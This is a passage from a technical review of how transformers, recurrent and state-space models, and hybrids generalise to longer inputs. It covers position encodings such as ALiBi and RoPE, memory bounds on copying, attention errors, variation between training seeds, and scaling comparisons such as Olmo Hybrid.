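The value has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now be 1. The model can work this out by counting, without knowing which entry came last. With these two devices, a transformer can simulate any computer program in a way that extends to longer runs, using a chain of thought only a constant factor longer than the run.

The proof relies on C\*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP that allows any number of different symbols and can check whether two match. As with C-RASP, the guarantee holds for an idealised learner. Real models have a fixed vocabulary, so they would eventually run out of single-token signposts.

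In experiments, transformers trained from scratch didn't extend their chains of thought to longer inputs on parity, logical formulas or rearrangements. Adding signposts and records of changes could help. The same ideas also helped when used in prompts for three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Predicting whether a model will extend a task to longer inputs therefore requires knowing what it writes at each step and how it later finds the information it needs, not just that it uses chain of thought.

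Repeating layers is another way to add steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) considers tasks, including parity, copying and addition, that a model can solve by repeating one RASP-L program as many times as the input requires. Looped transformers that adjusted the number of loops to the problem did better on longer inputs than the alternatives tested.

### From a guarantee to a forecast

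If a task has a C-RASP program, the idealised learner will find the right rule once its training inputs are long enough. This guarantee is not enough to predict whether a particular transformer trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens will generalise to longer ones. Fifty tokens may be too few, gradient descent may not behave like the idealised learner, and the model's random seed may be one that fails to generalise.

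The absence of a program doesn't guarantee failure either. The main theorem of Huang and colleagues doesn't rule out that a transformer succeeds at twice its training length on a task outside the class. They can prove failure only if the test length may grow much faster than the training length. Addition of arbitrarily long numbers, for example, has no limit transformer. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. After training on 30-digit numbers, however, models could add 60-digit ones.

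For small transformers on regular languages, the forecasts are nevertheless good, especially forecasts of failure. If a task lies outside C-RASP, there is strong reason to expect errors soon after the training length, and more data of the same length probably won't help. A model trained on a task inside C-RASP still needs to be tested on longer inputs.

Forecasts for large pretrained models are much less reliable. Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose not to test any, because results would depend on the prompt and the training data. They cite a 2025 study by Mayank Jobanputra and colleagues as evidence that C-RASP ultimately limits pretrained models too. But a forecast of this kind also needs an exact description of the task, which is available for parity or a file format with a fixed depth of nested brackets, but not for most of what people ask of an assistant.

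## Is it better to build in a preference for nearby tokens or to learn long-range dependency?

Transformers often fail on longer inputs because they can't reliably find the token they need, such as the next number to add. A built-in preference for nearby tokens makes some of these searches easier but makes distant information harder to use. Which effect matters more depends on whether a task needs a short summary of the past or an exact detail from far back.

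### How each architecture favours nearby tokens

Convolutional filters and sliding windows put a hard limit on how far information can travel. With 24 layers and windows of 128 tokens, the limit is 24 × 128 = 3,072 tokens. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, think trained models are unlikely to use this whole range.

In a recurrent network, the past fades instead. If each step multiplies a stored value by γ, half of the value remains after

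$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \gamma}$$

tokens. That is about 69 tokens for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999. Gated DeltaNet and similar models compute γ from each token, so they can learn to keep a value for much longer by setting γ close to 1. Their preference for recent tokens is therefore partly learned.

Plain softmax attention has no such preference, but a position encoding can add one.

### ALiBi: a fixed penalty for distance

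The first transformers added a vector for each position to the token's own vector. Learned position vectors, like GPT-2's, can't be used beyond the training length. The alternative was to compute the vectors with a fixed formula made of sine waves, which its designers hoped would extend to longer texts. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) found that it barely does. They trained a model on passages of 512 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Perplexity improved with up to 20 extra tokens, stayed level up to 50 and then got worse.

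Their replacement, Attention with Linear Biases (ALiBi), subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score:

$$a_{t,s} \propto \exp\!\big(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt d \; - \; m\,(t-s)\big)$$

The slope *m* is fixed before training and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. The penalty multiplies the unnormalised weight of a token at distance *D* by $e^{-mD}$:

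| Slope | Multiplier at distance 20 | Multiplier at distance 1,000 | Distance at which the weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.00005 | About 10⁻²¹⁷ | 1.4 tokens |
| 1/16 | 0.29 | About 10⁻²⁷ | 11 tokens |
| 1/256 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 177 tokens |

The penalty has the same form as the decay of a recurrent state, with a factor of $e^{-m}$ per token (about 0.996 for the smallest slope). But distant tokens stay in the KV cache, so a close enough match between query and key can outweigh the penalty. With a slope of 1/256, a token 1,000 positions back needs a score about 3.9 higher than that of a token with no penalty to receive the same weight.

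Press and colleagues used ALiBi to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, it matched the perplexity of a model with sinusoidal position embeddings trained at that longer length. ALiBi models did best at about twice their training length and still performed well at 10,000 tokens. These results are good evidence that the models remain stable on longer texts, but only weak evidence that they use distant information. Most of what helps to predict the next word is nearby, so a model can have low perplexity on a long text while making very little use of its beginning.

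Press and colleagues also tried learning the slopes during training, but those models didn't extrapolate well. Slopes that work at 1,024 tokens may not work at 10,000, and the training loss measures performance only at the training length.

### Rotary encodings, and no encoding at all

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) treats each query and key as a set of points in a plane and rotates every point by an angle proportional to its token's position. For one such pair of coordinates,

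$$(R_{t\theta}\, q)^\top (R_{s\theta}\, k) = q^\top R_{(s-t)\theta}\, k$$

where $R_\phi$ rotates by the angle φ and θ is the angle per token. The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens but not on where they stand in the text. Different pairs of coordinates rotate at different speeds, commonly from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian.

With rotary encoding, the model learns how to treat each combination of rotation angles rather than applying a fixed penalty on distance, and long texts contain combinations that never occurred in training. The slowest pair of dimensions turns only about 0.2 radians over 2,000 tokens, but about 2 radians over 20,000. In the tests by Press and colleagues, a rotary model trained on 512-token sequences improved with up to 200 extra tokens, then got worse.

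Developers usually deal with this by slowing the rotations, so that the angles in a longer text stay closer to the range seen in training. *LeRoPE* (2026) tests a version of rotary encoding whose rotation speeds are learned in training. Without any adjustment, its performance on texts beyond the training length degraded more sharply than that of ordinary rotary encoding. With an adjustment, it did better at finding a single fact in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. As with ALiBi's slopes, learning the encoding didn't by itself help the model extrapolate.

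Other recent variants behave differently past the training length. With the version in *Beyond Real* (2025), perplexity starts to rise at the same length as with ordinary rotary encoding, but it rises more slowly. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) combines sliding windows of *W* tokens with an encoding that reuses the same *W* angles throughout the text, so longer texts introduce no new angles. This combination stayed stable beyond the training length when ordinary rotary encoding and its rescaled versions didn't, but it still needs testing on larger models.

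A transformer can also do without a positional encoding, because the causal mask already gives it some information about order. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained language models with positional encodings, then removed the encodings and briefly retrained the models at the original length. The models then handled longer texts without training on them, and did so better than models with rescaled rotary encodings. The researchers argue that positional encodings speed up pretraining considerably, but that relying on them too much prevents models from generalising to longer inputs.

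### What a fixed-size memory costs

Copying a text exactly is the hardest case for a model with a fixed-size state. A random letter carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information, so 1,000 random letters need about 4,700 bits. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this into a bound for any model whose memory doesn't grow with its input. A state of *b* bits has $2^b$ possible values, and there are $D^L$ strings of *L* symbols from an alphabet of *D*. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on the state, so

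$$\Pr[\text{correct copy}] \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

A state that is ten bits too small can copy only about one string in 1,000.

In practice, this bound still allows long strings. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits, enough for about 6,800 random letters. Jelassi and colleagues therefore also trained models to copy, to test whether they learn to use this capacity.

On strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than Mamba, and LSTMs didn't learn the task. When trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on up to 1,000, Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as strings exceeded the training length. They failed because the rule they learned in training didn't work on longer strings. The bound can't explain the failure, because a string of 51 letters needs only 240 bits.

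Transformers did better, though the margin depended on the position encoding. Those with ALiBi or no position encoding did far better on long strings than those with rotary encoding. The best design, Hard-ALiBi, restricts some heads to a short window of recent tokens and lets others attend to the whole text without penalty. It was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

Hard-ALiBi works well because copying needs access to both nearby and distant tokens. The model finds its place with the lookup described earlier, but searches for the last few letters it wrote instead of a single token. Heads with short windows identify this sequence, and unrestricted heads search for it. This works as long as the sequence occurs only once. For random strings of length $L$ from an alphabet of size $D$, the probability that some sequence of *n* letters repeats is below $L^2/D^n$, which for 1,000 letters is about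 8% with *n* = 5 and 0.3% with *n* = 6. When the researchers repeated sequences in the test strings, accuracy held up for repeats of up to four letters and fell from five onwards, as expected if the model copies this way. The method also fails on long strings of only two symbols, because there are just 32 different sequences of five.

Recurrent networks can do very well at retrieval if the query comes before the text to be searched. In one test by Jelassi and colleagues, the model read a string, then a short sequence from it, and had to output what followed that sequence. Transformers performed well on strings about three times as long as those in training, while Mamba and the LSTM did poorly. In a second version, the short sequence came before the string, so a recurrent network could store that sequence and search for it while reading, without storing the rest of the string. Mamba and the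 LSTM generalised perfectly and beat the transformers with ALiBi and with no positional encoding.

The same weakness appears in pretrained language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. They gave each model a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion), even though Mamba models had slightly better perplexity at equal size. Shuffling the words of a text before asking the models to copy it hurt Mamba more than Pythia, presumably because ordinary text is easier to compress into Mamba's small state.

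Training can fix some failures of this kind but not all. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) argues that simple changes to training should be enough for recurrent models to handle longer inputs. Such changes may help with a string of 51 letters, but no training can store 4,700 bits in a state that holds fewer.

### When a tool supplies the memory

Chain of thought doesn't remove the memory limit either, because a model with a fixed-size state has to process its chain of thought through that same state. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2026) prove that such a model eventually fails on tasks where the number of likely answers grows with the size of the problem, such as adding longer and longer numbers. This holds however long the chain of thought is, and also for a fixed-size model that can call an external tool only once.

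With unlimited calls to a tool, a model can turn a problem with distant dependencies into a series of local ones. In the addition experiments, the tool let the model move pointers one symbol left or right and read the symbol at each pointer. To add two numbers, the model read one digit from each, added them with the carry, wrote down the result and moved both pointers. Each step needed only a few recent tokens.

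Mamba and an LSTM trained on numbers of up to five digits added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers with the same training didn't extrapolate. When trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by a one-digit number, Mamba was again perfect at 1,000 digits, while Pythia got 79% right at 20 digits and almost nothing right beyond that. A transformer with sliding windows got 25% right at 13 digits. Its memory is also fixed in size, so a small memory and a preference for nearby tokens aren't enough to explain the recurrent networks' success.

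These models learned from records of every step of a correct algorithm, so they didn't have to discover the procedure themselves. Without the tool, they showed little or no length generalisation. Gains were smaller on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution doubles in length with each extra disk. After training on puzzles with up to eight disks, the best of ten Mamba runs solved 49% of puzzles with 12 disks.

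The researchers also fine-tuned Mamba and Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters to fix a bug that spanned many files, training them on programs of up to 16 files. Both models did well on small programs, and Pythia did better when the training records came from a real coding agent. On larger programs, Mamba stayed much more accurate if it had learned to run the code, change a few files and run it again, but it failed if it had learned to print all the files at once and then write every correction. How a model uses its tools can therefore matter as much as its architecture.

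### What learned access costs

Attention can in principle retrieve any earlier token exactly, but it has to learn which one to retrieve. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a task that requires remembering a single bit. The model reads a series of instructions, each paired with a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" requires the model to output the bit from the latest "write". After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the answer is 0.

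Training sequences had 512 symbols, and about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". Test sequences had 98% or 10% "ignore" instructions, which is possible under the training distribution but very rare. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs. Transformers trained on 20 times as many examples got almost everything right on the training distribution but made occasional errors on both kinds of rare sequence. Their error rates varied widely between seeds and even within a single training run.

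One cause is dilution. If the right token scores 5 points higher than each of *N* others, its share of attention is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + N}$$

which is 75% for *N* = 50 but only 23% for *N* = 500. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because transformers also made errors when the right token was close by. The model also has to prefer the latest "write" to all earlier ones, and Liu and colleagues prove for a simplified one-layer model that attention can settle firmly on the wrong one unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

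The researchers trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to eliminate these errors. Adding a loss term that rewards concentrated attention cut errors by about a factor of ten, but some of these models then concentrated their attention on the wrong "write". Larger models and more data of the original kind helped a little. Training on a mixture that included the rare sequences worked best by a wide margin. It produced no detectable errors in 6 of 25 runs, and no other method reliably eliminated them.

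Later work supports both parts of this explanation. The flip-flop task is essentially the memory-cell task on which transformers failed to generalise to longer sequences in the work on C-RASP. Dilution probably also affects tasks that transformers otherwise do well. In *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on sequences of length up to 25 to recall the value paired with a given key. Its accuracy was still perfect at length 40 but fell to 80% at length 100, which they attribute to attention becoming less sharp.

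Liu and colleagues suggest that the same errors cause some of the false statements language models generate about text in their context. They didn't test this, and they note that it would be hard to test in a model whose training data nobody controls.

### Can pretraining replace a built-in bias?

For some years, the strongest argument for building in a bias towards long sequences was that S4, an early state-space model, did far better than transformers on the Long Range Arena, a set of tests with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. In one test, a model receives a picture as a single line of pixels and has to decide whether a path connects two points.

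Ido Amos, Jonathan Berant and Ankit Gupta showed in 2023 that much of this gap came from starting with random weights. They first trained each model to fill in missing parts of the task's own inputs, without labels or outside data, and then trained it to give the answers. After this, ordinary transformers matched S4. State-space models also improved, beating the best earlier result by 20 percentage points on a harder version of the path test with 65,536 pixels. The special structure S4's designers had given its weights became mostly unnecessary.

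This suggests that S4's built-in bias mainly supplied what a transformer could learn from the inputs alone. But the Long Range Arena tests models on data similar to their training data. A transformer that has learned which positions to attend to in images of one size may still fail on larger ones. Pretraining also doesn't affect the bound on copying.

### Can a hybrid have both?

In principle, a hybrid can solve tasks that neither of its components can solve alone. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, considers a task in which the model receives a string of *n* bits followed by a position *j*, and must add the bit at position *j* to the parity of the whole string, modulo 2. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the parity is 1, so the answer is 1. A practical equivalent would be looking up one event in a log and interpreting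 it in light of all the others.

Steifer's proofs assume that numbers have a fixed precision. One Gated DeltaNet layer can then compute the parity while two attention layers fetch the bit, without any chain of thought. Attention alone needs a chain of thought that grows as a power of *n*. Gated DeltaNet alone needs a state of at least *n* − 1 bits, because it reads the string before it learns which bit it will need. (The construction writes each bit twice, which avoids the need for negative eigenvalues.)

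Training often doesn't produce such a division of labour. Phan and colleagues combined LSTMs with attention in five ways and trained each hybrid on sequences of length up to 25, either to add numbers modulo 10 or to recall the value paired with a key. The table shows accuracy (%) on longer sequences. Chance on addition is 10%.

| Model | Addition, length 30 | Addition, length 50 | Recall, length 50 | Recall, length 100 |
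|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 53 | 28 |
| Transformer | 51 | 10 | 99 | 80 |
| LSTM, then attention | 63 | 10 | 99 | 89 |
| Attention, then LSTM | 20 | 10 | 99 | 76 |
| LSTM, attention, LSTM | 73 | 10 | 99 | 90 |
| Both in parallel | 11 | 10 | 99 | 82 |
| Both within each block | 45 | 10 | 99 | 92 |

Every hybrid gained the transformer's recall but lost the LSTM's ability to extend addition to inputs longer than those in training. This loss is especially striking in the third row, where the model's LSTM could have computed the sum by itself and the attention layers only had to pass it on. All the hybrids scored at least 99% at the training lengths, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the collapse.

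Phan and colleagues conclude that attention provides a shortcut that fits the training data, so the LSTM never has to learn the reusable rule. They therefore train the LSTM alone until it can keep the running sum, and then switch attention on. Hybrids trained this way scored above 90% on a task that required both addition and recall, on sequences three times as long as those in training. The architecture and the task were unchanged, so the improvement came from the order of training. Phan and colleagues tested only small models on one synthetic task and left out state-space models, which they expected to track state poorly.

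Language models show a similar effect for recall. Cabannes and colleagues trained hybrids with 1.4 billion parameters that alternated sliding-window attention with xLSTM layers, a form of linear recurrence, then tested whether the models could retrieve facts hidden in long texts. At 131,000 tokens, eight times the training length, models with windows of 128 to 512 tokens retrieved about 30% of the facts in the simplest version of the test. A model with a window of 2,048 retrieved almost none. The researchers suggest that a large window covers most of the dependencies in the training text, so the recurrent layers learn little about retaining information.

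Small windows hurt performance on shorter texts, so Cabannes and colleagues also tried picking a window of 128 or 2,048 at random for each training batch, then using only the large one for the last 10% of training. This preserved the long-range recall of the small window. The table compares the three models on other measures, where lower is better for perplexity and higher is better for the rest.

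| Window in training | Perplexity on code | Short-text benchmarks | LongBench | BABILong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.551 | 39.8 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| 2,048 | 2.523 | 40.9 | 11.1 | 7.3 |
| Random | 2.502 | 40.8 | 11.8 | 9.4 |

All three models did poorly on LongBench and BABILong, which test question answering and reasoning over long texts. The benefit of random windows on these tests also depended on the type of recurrence. When the researchers replaced xLSTM with Gated DeltaNet, random windows still improved recall of hidden facts, but the fixed large window did better on both tests. Perplexity was a poor guide to long-range recall throughout. Among the models with fixed windows, the one with the best perplexity was the worst at finding distant facts.

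Attention doesn't always interfere with a recurrent network. Malach and colleagues found that a hybrid of Mamba and attention did about as well as Mamba alone at addition with a tool. The effect can also depend on which layer the attention is in. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained three-layer recurrent models with short attention windows to add numbers modulo 5. They trained the models on sequences of up to 40 numbers and tested them on 80. Widening the window from 5 to 40 tokens in the bottom layer reduced accuracy from 71% to 19%, which is about chance. The same change in the top layer had little effect on average accuracy (75%, compared with 69% without the change, over seven seeds) but reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 22 points to 6.

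## How much do data, scale and random seed change what the architecture favours?

Widening the attention window in a recurrent model's top layer mainly made results vary less between random seeds, so architecture can affect how much runs differ as well as which rule a typical run learns. Many of the comparisons so far used only a few runs per setting, and several reported only the best run, so they provide little evidence about the full range of outcomes. The architecture's influence also depends on the training data, pretraining and model size.

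### One average, two kinds of model

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 transformers per setting, differing only in seed, on the question-formation task. A model can learn to move either the main auxiliary (the hierarchical rule) or the first one (the linear rule). On test sentences that separate the two rules, a model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. The scores of six-layer models formed two clusters, with most runs at 100% and some at 0%.

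An average hides this completely. Suppose that 40 of 80 runs score 100% and the other 40 score 0%. The mean is

$$\frac{40 \times 100 + 40 \times 0}{80} = 50\%$$

but no model in the group gets half the sentences right. Each one is entirely consistent, and the only uncertainty is which kind a new training run will produce. If instead all 80 models picked the right auxiliary half the time, the mean would again be 50%, but testing one model would tell us roughly what to expect from the next.

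An experiment with only a few runs can easily miss one of the clusters. If 10% of runs learn the linear rule, the chance that five runs all fail to learn it is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. With 80 runs, the chance is about 0.02%.

When a paper doesn't report scores for individual runs, the standard deviation gives a rough check on whether every run scored either 0% or 100%. If they all did, and a fraction *p* scored 100%, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. DuSell and Cotterell's ordinary transformers put the main auxiliary first 64.5% of the time, which would give a standard deviation of about 48 percentage points. The actual figure was 25, so at least some of the five models must have applied the rules inconsistently. DuSell and Cotterell also stopped training when performance on familiar sentences levelled off, while Zhao and colleagues trained for 600,000 steps, which may explain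 part of the difference between their results.

Zhao and colleagues cite two earlier studies of models that generalised differently despite similar scores on the ordinary test set. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen reported large variation among copies of BERT, an early language model. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, in work first released in 2020, documented such differences on stress tests. They call the problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test score don't single out one model among many that behave differently elsewhere.

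### How unrelated sentences change the rule

The data affect how many runs end up in each cluster. Zhao and colleagues varied the training mixture using a method from a 2024 study by Tian Qin and colleagues, whose title describes the effect as "unstable hierarchical generalization". They left the questions alone, so every question in training still fitted both rules. They changed only the statements that the model had to copy, which were of two types:

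- Centre-embedded: "My unicorn who the dogs do like does move."
- Right-branching: "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait."

In the right-branching sentence, each auxiliary agrees with the nearest noun before it ("unicorn does", "dogs … do"), so a model can predict it from short word patterns. In the centre-embedded sentence, the nearest noun before "does" is "dogs", so to predict "does" instead of "do", the model has to connect it with "unicorn" across the clause in between. A model that has learned to do this for statements can use the same grouping of words to form questions.

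When almost none of the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models scored close to 0% on the test questions. When 10% were, the average jumped to about 80%, but some runs still followed the linear rule while others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded, some runs learned the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this training set may have lacked diversity.

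The data therefore changed how likely a model was to learn each rule, but both remained possible. The training questions alone could not explain this change, because they were consistent with both rules in every mixture.

More data can remove the variation between seeds. Zhao and colleagues gave new random weights to the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained transformer. They then continued training it on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 80 seeds per mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models didn't learn to answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% accuracy and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or better.

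This contrast probably arises because each MMLU question in training is a direct example of the task, while a copied statement gives only indirect evidence about question formation. The training loss did not split as MMLU performance did, and its distribution across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak.

For language models, the data can matter more than the choice between attention and linear recurrence, at least by some measures. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style transformers and Mamba models with up to about 420 million parameters on different collections of text. They fitted curves relating a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another, which show how far better prediction of one kind of text carries over to a different kind. Changing the pretraining data moved these curves more than any other change they tested.

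This is good evidence about average loss on text, but two architectures on the same curve can still differ on an unusual task. For example, Mamba and Pythia models of equal size had similar perplexity but very different success at finding a number in a phone book.

### What a pretrained model extrapolates

Pretraining replaces random initial weights with learned ones, so a pretrained model has its own inductive bias when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed an "inductive bias probe" to measure this bias. The probe tests whether a model extrapolates according to a particular "world model", meaning a set of states and a rule that assigns one of them to each input.

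In one of their tasks, a walker starts on square 1 of a row of five and moves according to a series of instructions. The state is the walker's current square. The researchers first train a model to predict the next instruction. They then give each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a small set of labelled sequences, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this many times with new random labels.

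The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2. A model that relies on the walker's position should therefore give them the same label, whatever that label happens to be. Sequences that end on different squares should often get different labels. If $m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, and $\phi(x)$ is the true state, the two measures are

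$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{same-state score} &= \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big] \\
\text{different-state score} &= 1 - \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Both are necessary, because a model that gives every input the same label gets a perfect same-state score and fails on the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to five architectures on this task and on the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The table shows the scores, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The first number in each cell is for a model that starts the small tasks from random weights, and the second is for a pretrained model.

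| Architecture | Walker, same square | Walker, different squares | Othello, same board | Othello, different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
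| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the walker task, the LSTM's lead over the transformer in the same-square score grew from 0.19 to 0.30 with pretraining. This fits the earlier evidence that recurrent networks tend to learn a reusable update, since following the walker's position is a simple case of state tracking.

On Othello, the architectures' same-board scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.71 with random weights, and pretraining narrowed that range to 0.56 to 0.70. But all five became worse at telling different boards apart. The pretrained LSTM scored best on both measures for the walker and worst on both for Othello, so the ranking of pretrained architectures doesn't carry over from one task to the other.

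All the pretrained models did well at the task they were trained for, with a legal top prediction every time for the walker and about 90% of the time in Othello. Vafa and colleagues think the models group together states that allow the same next moves. Two Othello boards can differ in many squares and still have identical legal moves, and training on next-move prediction does little to make a model separate them. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They found signs of this grouping in every architecture, so the training objective seems to matter more here than the choice of architecture.

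The same study has a more striking example from physics, although it involves only a transformer. The researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. A model that had learned to represent masses and distances should need little extra data to predict this force.

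After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. It was then fine-tuned on 10,000 solar systems, followed by a search for the formula that best described its predictions. Doing this for five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

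A formula search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no law, so the five formulas are good evidence that the model hadn't learned one general law, but weak evidence that it had learned five separate ones. It's also possible that the model represents masses and distances in a form that fine-tuning on forces doesn't easily make use of. Still, the model predicted orbits extremely well and did not extrapolate well on a closely related task.

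Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello models on new questions about the board, such as whether black or white had more pieces. Models with better probe scores tended to do better on these questions.

### Do the differences shrink in larger models?

Model size affects how consistently a model follows a rule, as well as its average performance. In the question-formation experiments of Zhao and colleagues, three-layer models scored around 70% on the test questions, and few reached 100%. Six-layer models trained on the same mixture mostly scored either 100% or 0%, so the average described individual models less well. The larger models had enough capacity to apply a rule systematically, but they still differed in which rule they applied.

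On other tasks, results varied less between training runs when the models were larger. Qwen2.5-1.5B reliably learned the multiple-choice format from the 10% mixture, whereas runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model had split into two clusters on the same mixture. When Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers slightly longer than those in training, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common outcome jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model per size could easily conclude that the capability appears at a fixed scale.

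Adding parameters doesn't always make a model more likely to generalise to longer sequences. On a counting task with 250 seeds per model size, the average accuracy of four-layer transformers on these sequences fell and then recovered as their layers got wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, so the average fell because fewer runs succeeded.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest large-scale comparison of architectures. It compares a hybrid with 7.0 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer with 6.8 billion parameters and nearly the same pretraining recipe. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers use sliding-window attention. The hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues, and keeps full attention in the remaining quarter. The experiment therefore compares recurrence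 with local attention, not with attention in general.

The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer. At the end of pretraining, it scored higher on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and multiple-choice questions, but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). After a further stage of training on selected data, it scored higher in all five areas, though that stage also differed somewhat in its data and batch size.

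On RULER, a test of retrieval and related skills in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. More than half of this gap comes from how the models handled position. The researchers had removed the hybrid's position encodings, a technique that Gelberg and colleagues proposed, while Olmo 3 used a rescaled rotary encoding. When both used the rescaled encoding, the hybrid scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid did slightly worse than Olmo 3 with either technique.

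Merrill and colleagues trained smaller versions with the same data and optimiser settings to see how the advantage changes with size. The table gives each model's average bits per byte of text on a set of mathematics, code and question-answering tasks, where lower is better. The models in each row have the same depth and width but not exactly the same number of parameters.

| Nominal size | Transformer | Hybrid | Gap |
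|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.155 | 1.077 | 0.078 |
| 190 million | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.059 |
| 370 million | 0.839 | 0.799 | 0.040 |
| 760 million | 0.747 | 0.717 | 0.030 |
| 1 billion | 0.682 | 0.669 | 0.013 |

The gap shrinks by a factor of six, the most direct evidence in these studies that architecture matters less at larger scale. Yet Merrill and colleagues conclude that the hybrid's advantage grows with scale, because they measure it in tokens saved. They project that a transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

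Both trends can hold at once. The researchers describe the loss of a model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The only coefficient that clearly differed between the two architectures was *B*, at 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid when β was fixed at 0.22. Suppose that nothing else differs. The gap in loss is then $11.2 / D^{0.22}$, which falls from 0.071 at 10 billion tokens to 0.026 at 1 trillion. But to match the hybrid, the transformer always needs

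$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

times as many tokens. Loss curves flatten as training continues, so even a tiny difference in loss eventually takes a great deal of data to make up.

The projections beyond 1 billion parameters are also very uncertain. At a training budget of 10²² operations, Merrill and colleagues project a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The two 7-billion-parameter models fit the trend well, with final losses of 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3.

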